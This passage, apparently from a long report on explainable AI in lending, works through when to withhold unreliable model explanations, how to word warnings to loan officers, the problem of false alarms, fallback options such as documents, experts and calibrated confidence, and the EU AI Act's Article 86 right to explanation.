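With c = 5 and L = 20 (in any unit, since only their ratio matters), the lender should withhold any explanation with more than a 25% chance of being bad if the fallback would prevent the whole loss. If the fallback prevented half the loss, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it prevented a quarter or less, withholding would bring no net benefit, even for an explanation that was certain to be bad.

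For the policy as a whole, withholding 250 explanations costs 250 × 5 = 1,250. It prevents 140 × 20 × e = 2,800e of loss. The two are equal when

e = 1,250 ÷ 2,800 = 0.45

So the fallback has to prevent about 45% of the harm from a bad explanation before the lender gains anything.

That figure is an average over the 250 cases, and some are more worth withholding than others. Suppose the rejector's scores fall into three bands:

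| Chance that the explanation is bad | Cases | Bad explanations | Withholding pays if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 8% | 750 | 60 | never |

At e = 0.45, withholding explanations in the top band gains 220, but withholding them in the middle band loses 210. The lender would do better to withhold 100 explanations than 250. If the threshold is set by staff capacity or a fixed share of cases, as both papers suggest, the total can look acceptable while more than half of the withheld cases lose money.

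The example also assumes a much better rejector than REX was on real ratings. Catching 140 of the 200 bad explanations while withholding 250 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.8. If the AUROC were 0.64 instead, and the scores of good and bad explanations followed bell curves of the same width, the 250 lowest-scoring explanations would include about 78 bad ones, compared with 50 if the lender picked at random. The share of bad explanations among those shown would fall only to 16%, and the fallback would have to prevent about 80% of the harm to break even.

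REX also withholds the recommendation, which raises c. In the loan example, 70% of recommendations with bad explanations are right, compared with 89% of those with adequate ones. If the same rates hold among the 250 withheld cases, about 196 of the withheld recommendations were right. The officer has to decide all 250 cases from scratch. If that doubles c to 10, the break-even point for the original policy rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

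### Finding values for the formula

A lender has to measure c, L and e on its own users. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a starting point, since it values an explanation by how much more accurate people are with it than without it. In its examples, that value depends on the task. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions in detecting deception, but for judging the sentiment of reviews they mostly offered little that people couldn't work out on their own. Hiding a good explanation would therefore harm decisions in the first task and barely affect them in the second.

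In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate photo and specification assessments. Only the second gain was statistically significant on its own. At those rates, hiding 110 adequate explanations would cause roughly two to four extra mistakes. That estimate holds only where the advice is mostly right, as it was in the experiment.

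The value of e is the hardest to guess. It could be negative, as it probably would have been for a filter that hid the mismatched photos in the bird experiment.

The probability p needs checking too. A classifier's score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance that the explanation is bad. To check, the developer can label a sample of explanations with similar scores and count the bad ones. Fifty labels may not be enough. If 28 of 50 are bad, the estimate is 56%, with a margin of about 14 points either way, so she still wouldn't know whether the group's true rate is above a 50% threshold. The effort seems worthwhile, because people in a study by He and colleagues made better decisions with quality scores that were closer to the true chance of a correct answer.

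### Hiding the evidence of a bad model

The main objection to withholding an explanation is that a strange explanation may be true. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants from one branch, and a faithful explanation gives the branch as a reason. A loan officer finds this absurd and rates the explanation poorly. A filter trained on her ratings then hides similar explanations and shows her only ones that look sensible. The model still favours that branch, but she no longer sees what may be her only sign of the problem.

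REX's benchmark labels have this problem. In the income and reoffending data, Stradiotti and colleagues marked race and sex as features that shouldn't matter, so an explanation that gave them weight tended to count as low-quality. If the model was using race, that explanation was the most important one. REX also withholds the prediction, so the biased recommendation doesn't reach the user. Hiding only the explanation would be worse, because a loan officer could refuse an applicant on the biased recommendation without seeing the reason for it.

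Officers may often fail to act on such signs. In the hospital trial, for instance, clinicians got little or no help from heatmaps showing that a biased model was relying on irrelevant features. This is a reason not to rely on the officer as the only safeguard, but it doesn't justify discarding the evidence.

A better response is to send these cases to someone who can investigate them. That requires separate scores for faithfulness and plausibility. REX's benchmark labels merge the two, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether the explanation is unfaithful or implausible.

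| | Plausible to the officer | Implausible to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Show it | Hold the recommendation and send both to a reviewer |
| Unfaithful | Withhold the explanation | Withhold the explanation and log a fault in the explainer |

A filter trained only on users' approval would let the bottom-left case through. The soccer ratings have this limitation because raters judged whether an explanation matched their own reasoning and could not tell whether it matched the model's. In the top-right case the recommendation is suspect, so REX's rule of withholding both the recommendation and the explanation is right. The same rule would discard recommendations in the bottom row that may be good.

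The reviewer has to see the original explanation, and the system should log the features listed in it. If 40 of the withheld explanations gave the branch as the main reason and ten officers shared the work, each would see about four of them and might dismiss them as oddities. The log would show all 40 together. Stradiotti and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, using the rejector's ratings to help correct models that have learned the wrong features.

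This answers the objection only if the faithfulness score sorts the cases reliably, and earlier sections showed that faithfulness tests can disagree. When they disagree about an implausible explanation, the lender should treat it as faithful until the reviewer has looked at it. Sending her a doubtful case wastes some of her time, but filing a faithful explanation as an explainer fault could hide a biased model for months. She also needs a random sample of the explanations that the filter let through, because the model may use the branch in many cases where the explanation lists it third or omits it.

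## Warning the user

When a lender withholds an explanation, the loan officer needs to know why. She also needs to know when an explanation she sees has failed a check. Many AI products show only the same general disclaimer under every answer.

### General disclaimers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this familiar disclaimer on 186 medical students. In each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected, and could then switch. They switched 15.3% of the time without the disclaimer and 15.9% with it. Because students in both groups rarely followed the advice, the disclaimer had little reliance to reduce. The trial also doesn't show whether switching was a mistake, since the cases were ambiguous.

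A disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the experiment, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. A fixed line urging them to verify the advice made them better at judging when to follow it, but only on the logic questions. Neither highlighting the words the model was least sure of nor implying an answer without stating it improved this judgment on either task. The interventions mostly made people follow the advice less often, even when it would have helped them.

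Some readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One of the 52 people surveyed in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. The survey also asked people to rate how much the disclaimer influenced them, but their answers probably don't measure this, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for people who saw one in a banner.

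Even extensive training in caution doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given optional ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it reviews. The paper distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and a disclaimer mostly affects doubt. In one experiment it cites, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends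 to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. That evidence is still thin, but it favours warnings specific to the case.

### What the warning should contain

A warning about a particular case can cover what failed, whether the recommendation itself is in doubt, and what the officer should do next. The second point is easy to get wrong. In the loan example, the system flagged 250 explanations. About 196 of the recommendations that came with them were right, and about 54, or 22%, were wrong. Among recommendations without a flag, 13% were wrong. The flagged recommendations are riskier, but an officer who rejected all of them would reject far more right ones than wrong ones.

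A vague warning could easily have this effect, because doubt about one part of a system spreads to the rest. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment that helped people notice when an AI's confidence figures were unreliable. Most of them noticed, but they also came to distrust the predictions and used the AI too little. A poor warning for the loan officer invites the same reaction:

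> AI explanations may be inaccurate. Please use your judgement.

This is true of every application, and she can't tell from it whether to doubt the reasons, the recommendation or both. A better warning for an explanation that failed the deletion test would be:

> The reasons listed for this refusal may not be the real ones. When we removed them from the application, the model's risk score hardly changed. The recommendation may still be right, as it is in about four out of five flagged cases. Check the applicant's income and debts against her bank statements before you decide. Do not quote these reasons in a refusal letter.

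The warning has to be different when the explanation is faithful but reveals a fault in the model:

> Do not use this recommendation. The model's main reason was the branch where the applicant applied, which should not affect a loan decision. We have sent the case to the model review team. Please decide the case from the documents.

Nobody has tested these two texts, but some evidence supports including a reason. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which warning labels on news helped people more when they came with an explanation, such as how the fact-checking worked.

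Leaving the doubtful reasons on screen beside the warning may not help. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, people who saw two conflicting explanations of a news claim were no better at spotting misinformation than people who saw none. Some examined the claim more closely, while others picked the explanation that matched what they already believed. A conflict between an explanation and a warning may affect people differently, but the lender could put the doubtful reasons behind a link until it has tested showing them beside the warning.

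### Wording the doubt

One experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review compared ways for a language model to express doubt. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, 290 with the help of an AI search engine and 114 without. The AI was right half the time. In one group, half of its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

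When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, users' overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. When it expressed doubt impersonally, accuracy was 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without the AI scored 74.2%.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
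| First-person group: answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

These detailed figures come from an exploratory analysis. They suggest that an AI's expressions of doubt help people resist wrong answers but make them miss some right ones, and that they miss fewer when the doubt is worded in the first person. But first-person doubt made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the AI that never expressed doubt.

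The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. The loan model is right 85% of the time. If doubt changed the officer's decisions as much as it did here, adding it at random would change her accuracy by

0.85 × (−3.0) + 0.15 × 8.4 = −1.3 percentage points

with first-person wording and by −7.7 points with impersonal wording. First-person doubt would pay only if the model were right less than about 74% of the time. Even the flagged recommendations are right more often than that, so a lender shouldn't express doubt about a recommendation when only its explanation has failed.

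Stating doubt is more useful when people have something to check. In a preliminary experiment on answers with citations, stated doubt made people check the citations more often. It made them less likely to accept an answer when the citation didn't match it, and had little effect when the citation did.

Users may not read mild phrases as doubt at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question when they could look it up instead. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "It's most likely", which is almost as often as the 88% after "I'm sure it's". If a lender writes "these are most likely the reasons" as a caution, the officer will probably take it as an assurance.

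### Timing the warning

A permanent display of reliability can fail even when it is accurate. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the photo themselves. The automatic inspection's reliability fell from 90% to 50% when a storm began. An on-screen indicator showed the reliability throughout, including the drop.

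The system treated participants as trusting automatic inspection too much if they chose it when manual inspection was more reliable. If they had also done this at either of the previous two checkpoints, participants in four of the five groups got a cue right after choosing. The written cue was "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Accuracy, storm |
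|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the indicator and the thunder. Only the written message led to significantly more manual choices during the storm than no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that its mention of a "choice" helped people see what to do next. The message also made participants better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and 78 of the 194 people who started were not counted because they inspected too few checkpoints, so the result needs repeating.

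A lender can't copy the trigger directly, because it depends on knowing when the officer would do better alone. But the lender can respond to her behaviour. If she accepts three flagged recommendations in a row without opening the documents, the system could show a short message before the next one. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) criticises Okamura and Yamada's rule for counting only wrong choices and ignoring what the user has experienced, such as the tasks on which they saw the AI fail. Its own method uses that history to predict whether the user will rely on the AI. Selective warnings also spare users from watching an indicator all day, which can increase their workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*.

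### False alarms

Even a well-written warning loses its value if it is usually wrong. The share of warnings that are right depends on the detector and on how common bad explanations are:

share of warnings that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of explanations that are bad, c is the share of bad ones the detector catches, and f is the share of good ones it flags by mistake. The detector in the loan example catches 70% of bad explanations and flags 13.75% of good ones. For every 1,000 explanations:

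| Share that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 110 | 56% |
| 5% | 35 | 131 | 21% |

The detector is the same in both rows, so a lender that improves its explainer without adjusting the detector will get less reliable warnings. To get back to 56% when only 5% of explanations are bad, the detector would have to flag no more than 2.9% of the good ones.

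If the officer spends ten minutes on each warning, she needs about 18 minutes to find one bad explanation when 20% are bad, and 47 minutes when 5% are. She may reasonably start to dismiss warnings, and will then dismiss the 35 correct ones too. Hospitals have long had this problem. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible.

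People also ignore correct warnings. In the drone experiment, the red sign appeared for 67% of its group at the tenth checkpoint and still for 56% at the fifteenth, because most of them kept choosing the unreliable inspection. In the other group, the written message appeared for 45% at the tenth checkpoint, 38% at the fourteenth and 7% at the fifteenth.

The simplest remedy is to warn the officer only about the explanations with the worst scores. In the previous section's example, 80 of the 100 explanations with the worst scores were bad, so four out of five warnings would be right. But the officer would get no warning about the other 120 bad explanations.

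### Explanations that carry no warning

Those 120 might then look more trustworthy than if there were no warnings. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this with news headlines in 2020 and called it the *implied truth effect*. Without any warnings, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked the headlines without warnings and found nothing wrong.

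It isn't clear whether the same happens with AI output. The medical-question experiment allows a rough test, because in two groups the AI expressed doubt about only half of its answers. If the lack of expressed doubt made wrong answers more believable, these groups should have been less accurate on wrong answers without it than people whose AI never expressed doubt. Their accuracy was 43.6% and 32.8%, compared with 33.0%, so there is no sign of this effect. On right answers without expressed doubt, they were somewhat more accurate (92.2% and 94.8%, compared with 88.5%), which may mean that they trusted confident answers more. The researchers didn't design the experiment to test this and estimated the two sets of figures separately, so small differences mean little.

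The loan officer would be wrong to take the absence of a warning as approval of the recommendation. When no warning appears, 13% of recommendations are wrong, compared with 15% overall. The system checks only the explanations, and it misses many bad ones.

Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by also marking some true headlines as verified, which let readers tell checked headlines from unchecked ones. A lender could similarly label every explanation, but "verified" would claim too much. "Reasons tested, no fault found; recommendation not tested" is clumsier but accurate. Untested explanations should have their own label.

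### Answering "why did you say that?"

When the assistant is a language model, the officer can ask it for reasons directly. Its answer may be unfaithful, so the assistant should separate what the officer can check from what it can only guess about itself:

> Her file lists debts of £14,000 against an income of £30,000 (page 2) and two missed payments (page 5). Those facts support a refusal, but I can't confirm that they led to my recommendation. The file also contains a comment from the branch manager, which may have influenced the recommendation.

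The page references give her something to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. The last two sentences keep her from taking the debts as the proven cause. They also warn her of a specific possible problem, which is more useful than a general remark that language models can't always explain themselves.

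OpenAI and Anthropic both publish norms that apply to such answers. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, contained a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should also consider the stakes. The manager's possible influence falls under this rule, since an officer who knew about it would want to look at the case again. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also not lie about its reasoning, and the reasoning it shows should reflect what drives its behaviour.

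Training aims for these standards but doesn't guarantee them. A model could be honest by either standard and still give the wrong reason, because it may have no reliable way to find out what drove its answer. Reruns without the manager's comment give better evidence, and the assistant can include the result in its answer: "Without the manager's comment, the recommendation changed to approval in both reruns." The officer can then act on a test result instead of relying on the model's account of itself.

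## Choosing what to offer instead

After a warning, the loan officer still has to decide on the application. The simplest response is to hide the failed explanation and leave the recommendation on screen. This probably does little to reduce overreliance, because most of the influence on her decision comes from the recommendation itself.

In Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, a wrong verdict alone shifted belief about 70% as much as a wrong verdict with a false reason. At the rates from the used-car experiment, the officer would accept about 37 of the 60 wrong recommendations that come with bad explanations, and 36 if the explanations were hidden. Hiding the explanations would still stop her from learning false criteria or quoting them in a letter, but she needs something else to base her decisions on.

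### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They look for *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their clearest example is a maze in which the AI draws its route. The user traces the line and has to solve the maze herself only if it crosses a wall. If she can spot every wrong answer, the accuracy of the two together is

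m + (1 − m) × h

where m is the AI's accuracy and h is her accuracy alone. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, yet together they reach 82%. A loan model that is right 85% of the time and an officer who is right 80% of the time would reach 97%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. All five results where it did showed complementary performance. These came from tasks involving mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance, including one from a lending task with feature scores. The remaining three did show it, but people performed as well with just the recommendation and a confidence figure, so the explanation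 may have added nothing. The split is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments had been published.

Lending is a hard test for any explanation because verifying the AI's prediction is at least as hard as making the decision. Nothing in an applicant's file establishes whether she will repay. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical files can get the same prediction, yet one may default while the other repays. On their account, no explanation could let a loan officer verify a predicted default, and the lending result fits this.

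The same problem can arise in a maze that doesn't involve chance. Suppose the maze has three exits and the user must decide which is nearest. Showing a path to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because the user still has to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit.

Their argument is convincing when the goal is to outperform both the person and the AI, but explanations can reduce errors without achieving that. *Selective Explanations: Leveraging Human Input to Align Explainable AI* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, in which 118 and 161 people judged whether reviews were positive. Fok and Weld say that highlighted words don't let users verify the answer in this task. Yet Lai and colleagues found evidence that people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw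 only the highlights that they, or people like them, would consider relevant. Some of the benefits came from letting people give their own input. A lender should be careful about filtering explanations for relevance, because the filter would also hide the branch if the model was using it.

### Documents and past cases

The officer can't verify a prediction of default, but the system can help her check the facts behind it by linking each figure to the page it came from. She can then compare the stated income with the payslip. This helps when the attribution is unfaithful, because the documents are the same regardless of which inputs drove the prediction.

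Suppose 50 of the model's 150 wrong recommendations rest on a misread payslip or a missed debt. If the officer catches all 50 and decides 80% of them correctly, she gets 40 more cases right, and accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. Reading the documents won't reveal the other 100 errors, so better links to the evidence can't raise her accuracy any further.

An excerpt can mislead readers by leaving out the rest of the document. Fok and Weld contrast two highlighted passages. One, from a trusted source, states that Einstein was born in Ulm, which is enough to establish his birthplace. The other comes from a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly rates the review as positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who checks only the highlights will agree with the rating. The lender should therefore link to the full bank statement instead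 of quoting only the lines that support the recommendation.

Similar past cases take more work to prepare, but they show the officer how those loans turned out, which the applicant's file cannot. If 17 of 20 similar borrowers repaid, the repayment rate is 85%, with a margin of about 16 points either way, which is too imprecise to decide a close case. The lender also knows the outcomes only for people it approved. If it refused most applicants like this one, the few it accepted probably had something else in their favour, and their record will make this applicant look safer than she is.

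The lender should choose which features make two cases similar. A model that relies on the branch may treat applicants from the same branch as alike, and its examples would then seem to confirm its recommendation. In the bird experiment, experts resisted wrong answers far less often when the example photos matched those answers.

### A confidence figure

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80 of every 100 recommendations shown with "80%" are correct. A calibrated figure is most useful when the prediction itself is in doubt. The officer can read it in a second, and the lender needs only past cases with known outcomes to calibrate it.

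Fok and Weld's three unclear results suggest that a confidence figure can help as much as an explanation. When judging reviews, answering logic questions and classifying images, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, whether or not the confidence figure came with an explanation.

The lender has to calibrate the figure for the cases where it will appear. The loan model is right 85% of the time overall, but only about 78% of the time when the system has flagged the explanation. A figure calibrated on all applications would therefore be about seven points too high for the flagged cases. Even an accurate figure wouldn't reveal a learned shortcut, and it may not change behaviour, as the drone experiment showed.

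### Information without a recommendation

The system can also hide the recommendation and keep the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. One measured what the person already knew, one came with help, and one tested what they had learned. The simulated AI's explanations stated facts such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".

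| What the AI showed | People in the experiment | Better decisions with help | Learned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| The same, after the person had decided | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who had a recommendation could act on it without thinking about the explanation, while people without one had to work out what the fact implied. They cite a similar result for map displays, where people found their way equally well with and without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more about the area without them.

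The AI in these experiments was always right, so they don't show whether removing the recommendation would reduce overreliance. The explanations also made the task easy, since a person who reads that avocados are fatty only has to find the meal with avocado. And the explanations were facts about food, not accounts of the AI's reasoning, so a lender can't get this benefit by showing a failed attribution on its own. It has to give the officer facts from the file.

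Tim Miller's proposal for *evaluative AI* goes further. The system recommends nothing and sets out the evidence for and against each option. For a loan it might show:

> The evidence for refusal is debts of £14,000 against an income of £30,000 (page 2) and two missed payments (page 5). The evidence for approval is four years in the same job (page 3) and no missed payments in the past year (page 5).

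This resembles drawing the paths to all three exits, because the officer can compare the options without finding the case against the recommendation herself. It suits cases where explanations conflict or the recommendation looks wrong, but it takes longer, and evidence about its effects is limited. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) mentions an interactive version in which users could revise their ideas and see how the evidence fitted them. Users seemed to prefer it to a fixed critique after they had decided.

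Caution is warranted because Gong and colleagues found that two conflicting explanations of a news claim did not help people spot misinformation. Two lists of equal length can also suggest that the options are equally likely to be right. The lender should let the lists differ in length and check that the program that compiles them doesn't omit inconvenient facts.

### Deciding before seeing the output

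The system can also keep giving its recommendation but ask the officer to record her own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with making people wait before answering and showing the recommendation only on request. According to Gajos and Mamykina's summary, such measures can reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it.

People tend to dislike having to decide before they see the AI's explanation. In the 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who did this felt less competent and less in control than people whose likely decision the system had predicted, though the two groups' accuracy and learning didn't differ significantly. Deciding first also means doing the whole task on every case. A lender that required it for all 1,000 applications would lose most of the time the model was meant to save, but requiring it for the 100 with the worst explanation scores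 might be reasonable.

In those cases, the system should show the officer the documents first, record her decision, and only then show the recommendation. If she sees the recommendation together with the warning, she already knows the model's answer when she starts reading the file.

### A second opinion

A second model or officer can give another opinion on the same case, which costs more but may catch a wrong prediction. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two sources tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each source is right on 78% of flagged applications, and each case has only two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree, compared with 78% if they always make the same mistakes.

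| Share of the first source's errors that the second repeats | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (independent errors) | 66% | 93% |
| 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 80% | 91% | 81% |

The more errors two models share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A lender that chooses a second model because it usually confirms the first is therefore favoring a model that repeats the first one's mistakes. Two models trained on the same past decisions are likely to share errors, even if they come from different suppliers. The lender can measure the overlap by running both models on past loans with known outcomes and counting how many of the first model's mistakes the second repeats.

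Users are unlikely to make this adjustment themselves, since the used-car buyers took agreement as confirmation even when both assessments came from the same model. It may be safer not to show users when the assessments agree, and to send the case to a person when they disagree.

The officer's own decision is the easiest second opinion to get, provided she makes it before seeing the model's recommendation. A colleague's agreement likewise adds little if the colleague can already see that the model and the first officer both favoured refusal.

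### A human expert

Some cases need somebody with more knowledge or authority than the officer, such as when a faithful explanation shows that the model used the applicant's branch. Research on groups suggests when this is likely to help. Fok and Weld draw on work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who found that groups do well when a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. This requires:

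- a shared set of terms and rules;
- enough information to solve the problem;
- colleagues who can recognise a correct answer when they see it;
- a member with the ability, motivation and time to show them.

An expert who finds that the model counted the same debt twice can show the error to anyone. If she only has a bad feeling about the applicant's business, the loan officer can't tell whether that feeling predicts repayment better than the model's score does. Experts are therefore useful for finding errors of fact or method, but their opinions about who will repay deserve less weight.

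Experts are expensive, and the fallback can give them too much to do. At 20 minutes a case, the 250 flagged explanations would take 83 hours for every 1,000 applications. Delays also grow quickly as a reviewer approaches her limit. In the standard model of a queue, with one reviewer and random variation in when cases arrive and how long they take,

average time until a case is finished = 1 ÷ (cases she can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

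A reviewer who can handle 3 cases an hour and receives 2.4 finishes each one an average of 1.7 hours after it arrives. If 2.85 arrive per hour, about a fifth more, the average rises to 6.7 hours. At more than 3 an hour, the queue keeps growing. A change in the applicants or the explainer could easily raise the number of flagged cases by a fifth, and a lender that planned for the usual number will then face long delays.

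The lender also has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. If overdue cases go back to the officer with the original recommendation, the most doubtful applications will get the least scrutiny. If the reviewer works faster to keep up, she may start accepting recommendations without checking them, and every case will still be recorded as reviewed by an expert. Sending her only the 100 explanations with the worst scores would be better, and would cut her review time from 83 hours to 33.

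### No AI help

The officer can also decide entirely on her own. This is the right choice when the model may have a serious fault, because a bad model can do more harm than a good one does good. In the hospital trial, a reasonably accurate model without heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. If q is the chance that the model is biased, using it is worthwhile only when

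2.9 × (1 − q) > 11.3 × q

which means that q must be below about 20%. A hospital with those two models would do better to turn the AI off once it thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that it had the biased one. The threshold for a lender would depend on its own model and staff.

If the lender withdraws the AI, it loses the correct recommendations as well as the wrong ones, and the officer may no longer be good at deciding alone. The more reliable the model was, the less practice she will have had. Buçinca and colleagues cite a company that discontinued an accounting system after years of use, when it became clear that people had lost some of their skill. The nutrition experiments suggest a similar problem, since people who saw recommendations with explanations got no better at the task.

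Buçinca and colleagues tested *contrastive* explanations, which might help. These cover only the differences between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make, while most explanations list everything that counted towards the AI's choice. One model made a recommendation, a second predicted a typical person's answer, a third component found where the two differed, and a language model wrote up the differences. For example, the system might predict that a loan officer would approve an applicant because of her steady job, and explain that two missed payments outweighed it.

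In an experiment with 628 people choosing exercises, those who saw contrastive explanations improved their skill more than those who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions were no less accurate. Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach less, though that difference was only marginally significant. The experiment measured short-term learning, so it doesn't show whether the skill would last a year. Contrastive explanations also don't help when a model gives bad reasons, because they would teach those reasons more effectively. A lender can protect its officers' skill more simply by having them decide some ordinary applications each week without the AI.

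### Matching the response to the failure

The table below follows from the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Failure | What to do with the recommendation | What to offer first | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction may be wrong | Hide it until the officer has decided | The documents, with evidence for and against each option | A human expert, or no AI for this type of case |
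| The attribution is unfaithful | Show it after she has decided, without the listed reasons | The documents and a confidence figure calibrated on flagged cases | A recomputed explanation that passes the checks |
| Explanations conflict | Show it after she has decided | The result of changing the disputed feature and rerunning the model | A reviewer who can see both explanations |
| The officer misread a sound explanation | Keep it | A shorter or contrastive version that answers her question | Training with worked examples |

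When the attribution is unfaithful, asking for the officer's decision first takes some extra time but gives her a chance to notice that the documents support the opposite conclusion.

A system can't easily detect a misreading, because the explanation itself passes every check. One sign is a mismatch between the officer's written reasons and the explanation. If she has read the SHAP value for income as the size of the applicant's income shortfall, she needs a counterfactual showing what income would have changed the decision, not more scores that she could also misread.

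The table doesn't include cost, and the best response may be too expensive. If the lender can't afford an expert for every suspected error, the best cheap substitute is probably showing the documents before the recommendation. This requires no new model and addresses both doubtful facts and the tendency to accept a ready-made answer.

### Reasons the law requires

A lender that hides a bad explanation from its loan officer may still have to explain the decision to the applicant. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation that lets the user, here the officer, verify the answer is useful even if it is unfaithful. But an applicant who asks why the lender refused her is entitled to the true reasons, even if they wouldn't help anyone check the decision.

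In the European Union, this right comes most directly from Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a *deployer*, here the lender, bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where another EU law already provides it.

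The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Having an officer make the final decision probably won't change this, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*. The guidelines would also treat several AI systems as one if their combined output influences an individual decision, so a fallback model could become part of the same high-risk system. The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

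The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, but it didn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The official text on EUR-Lex attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

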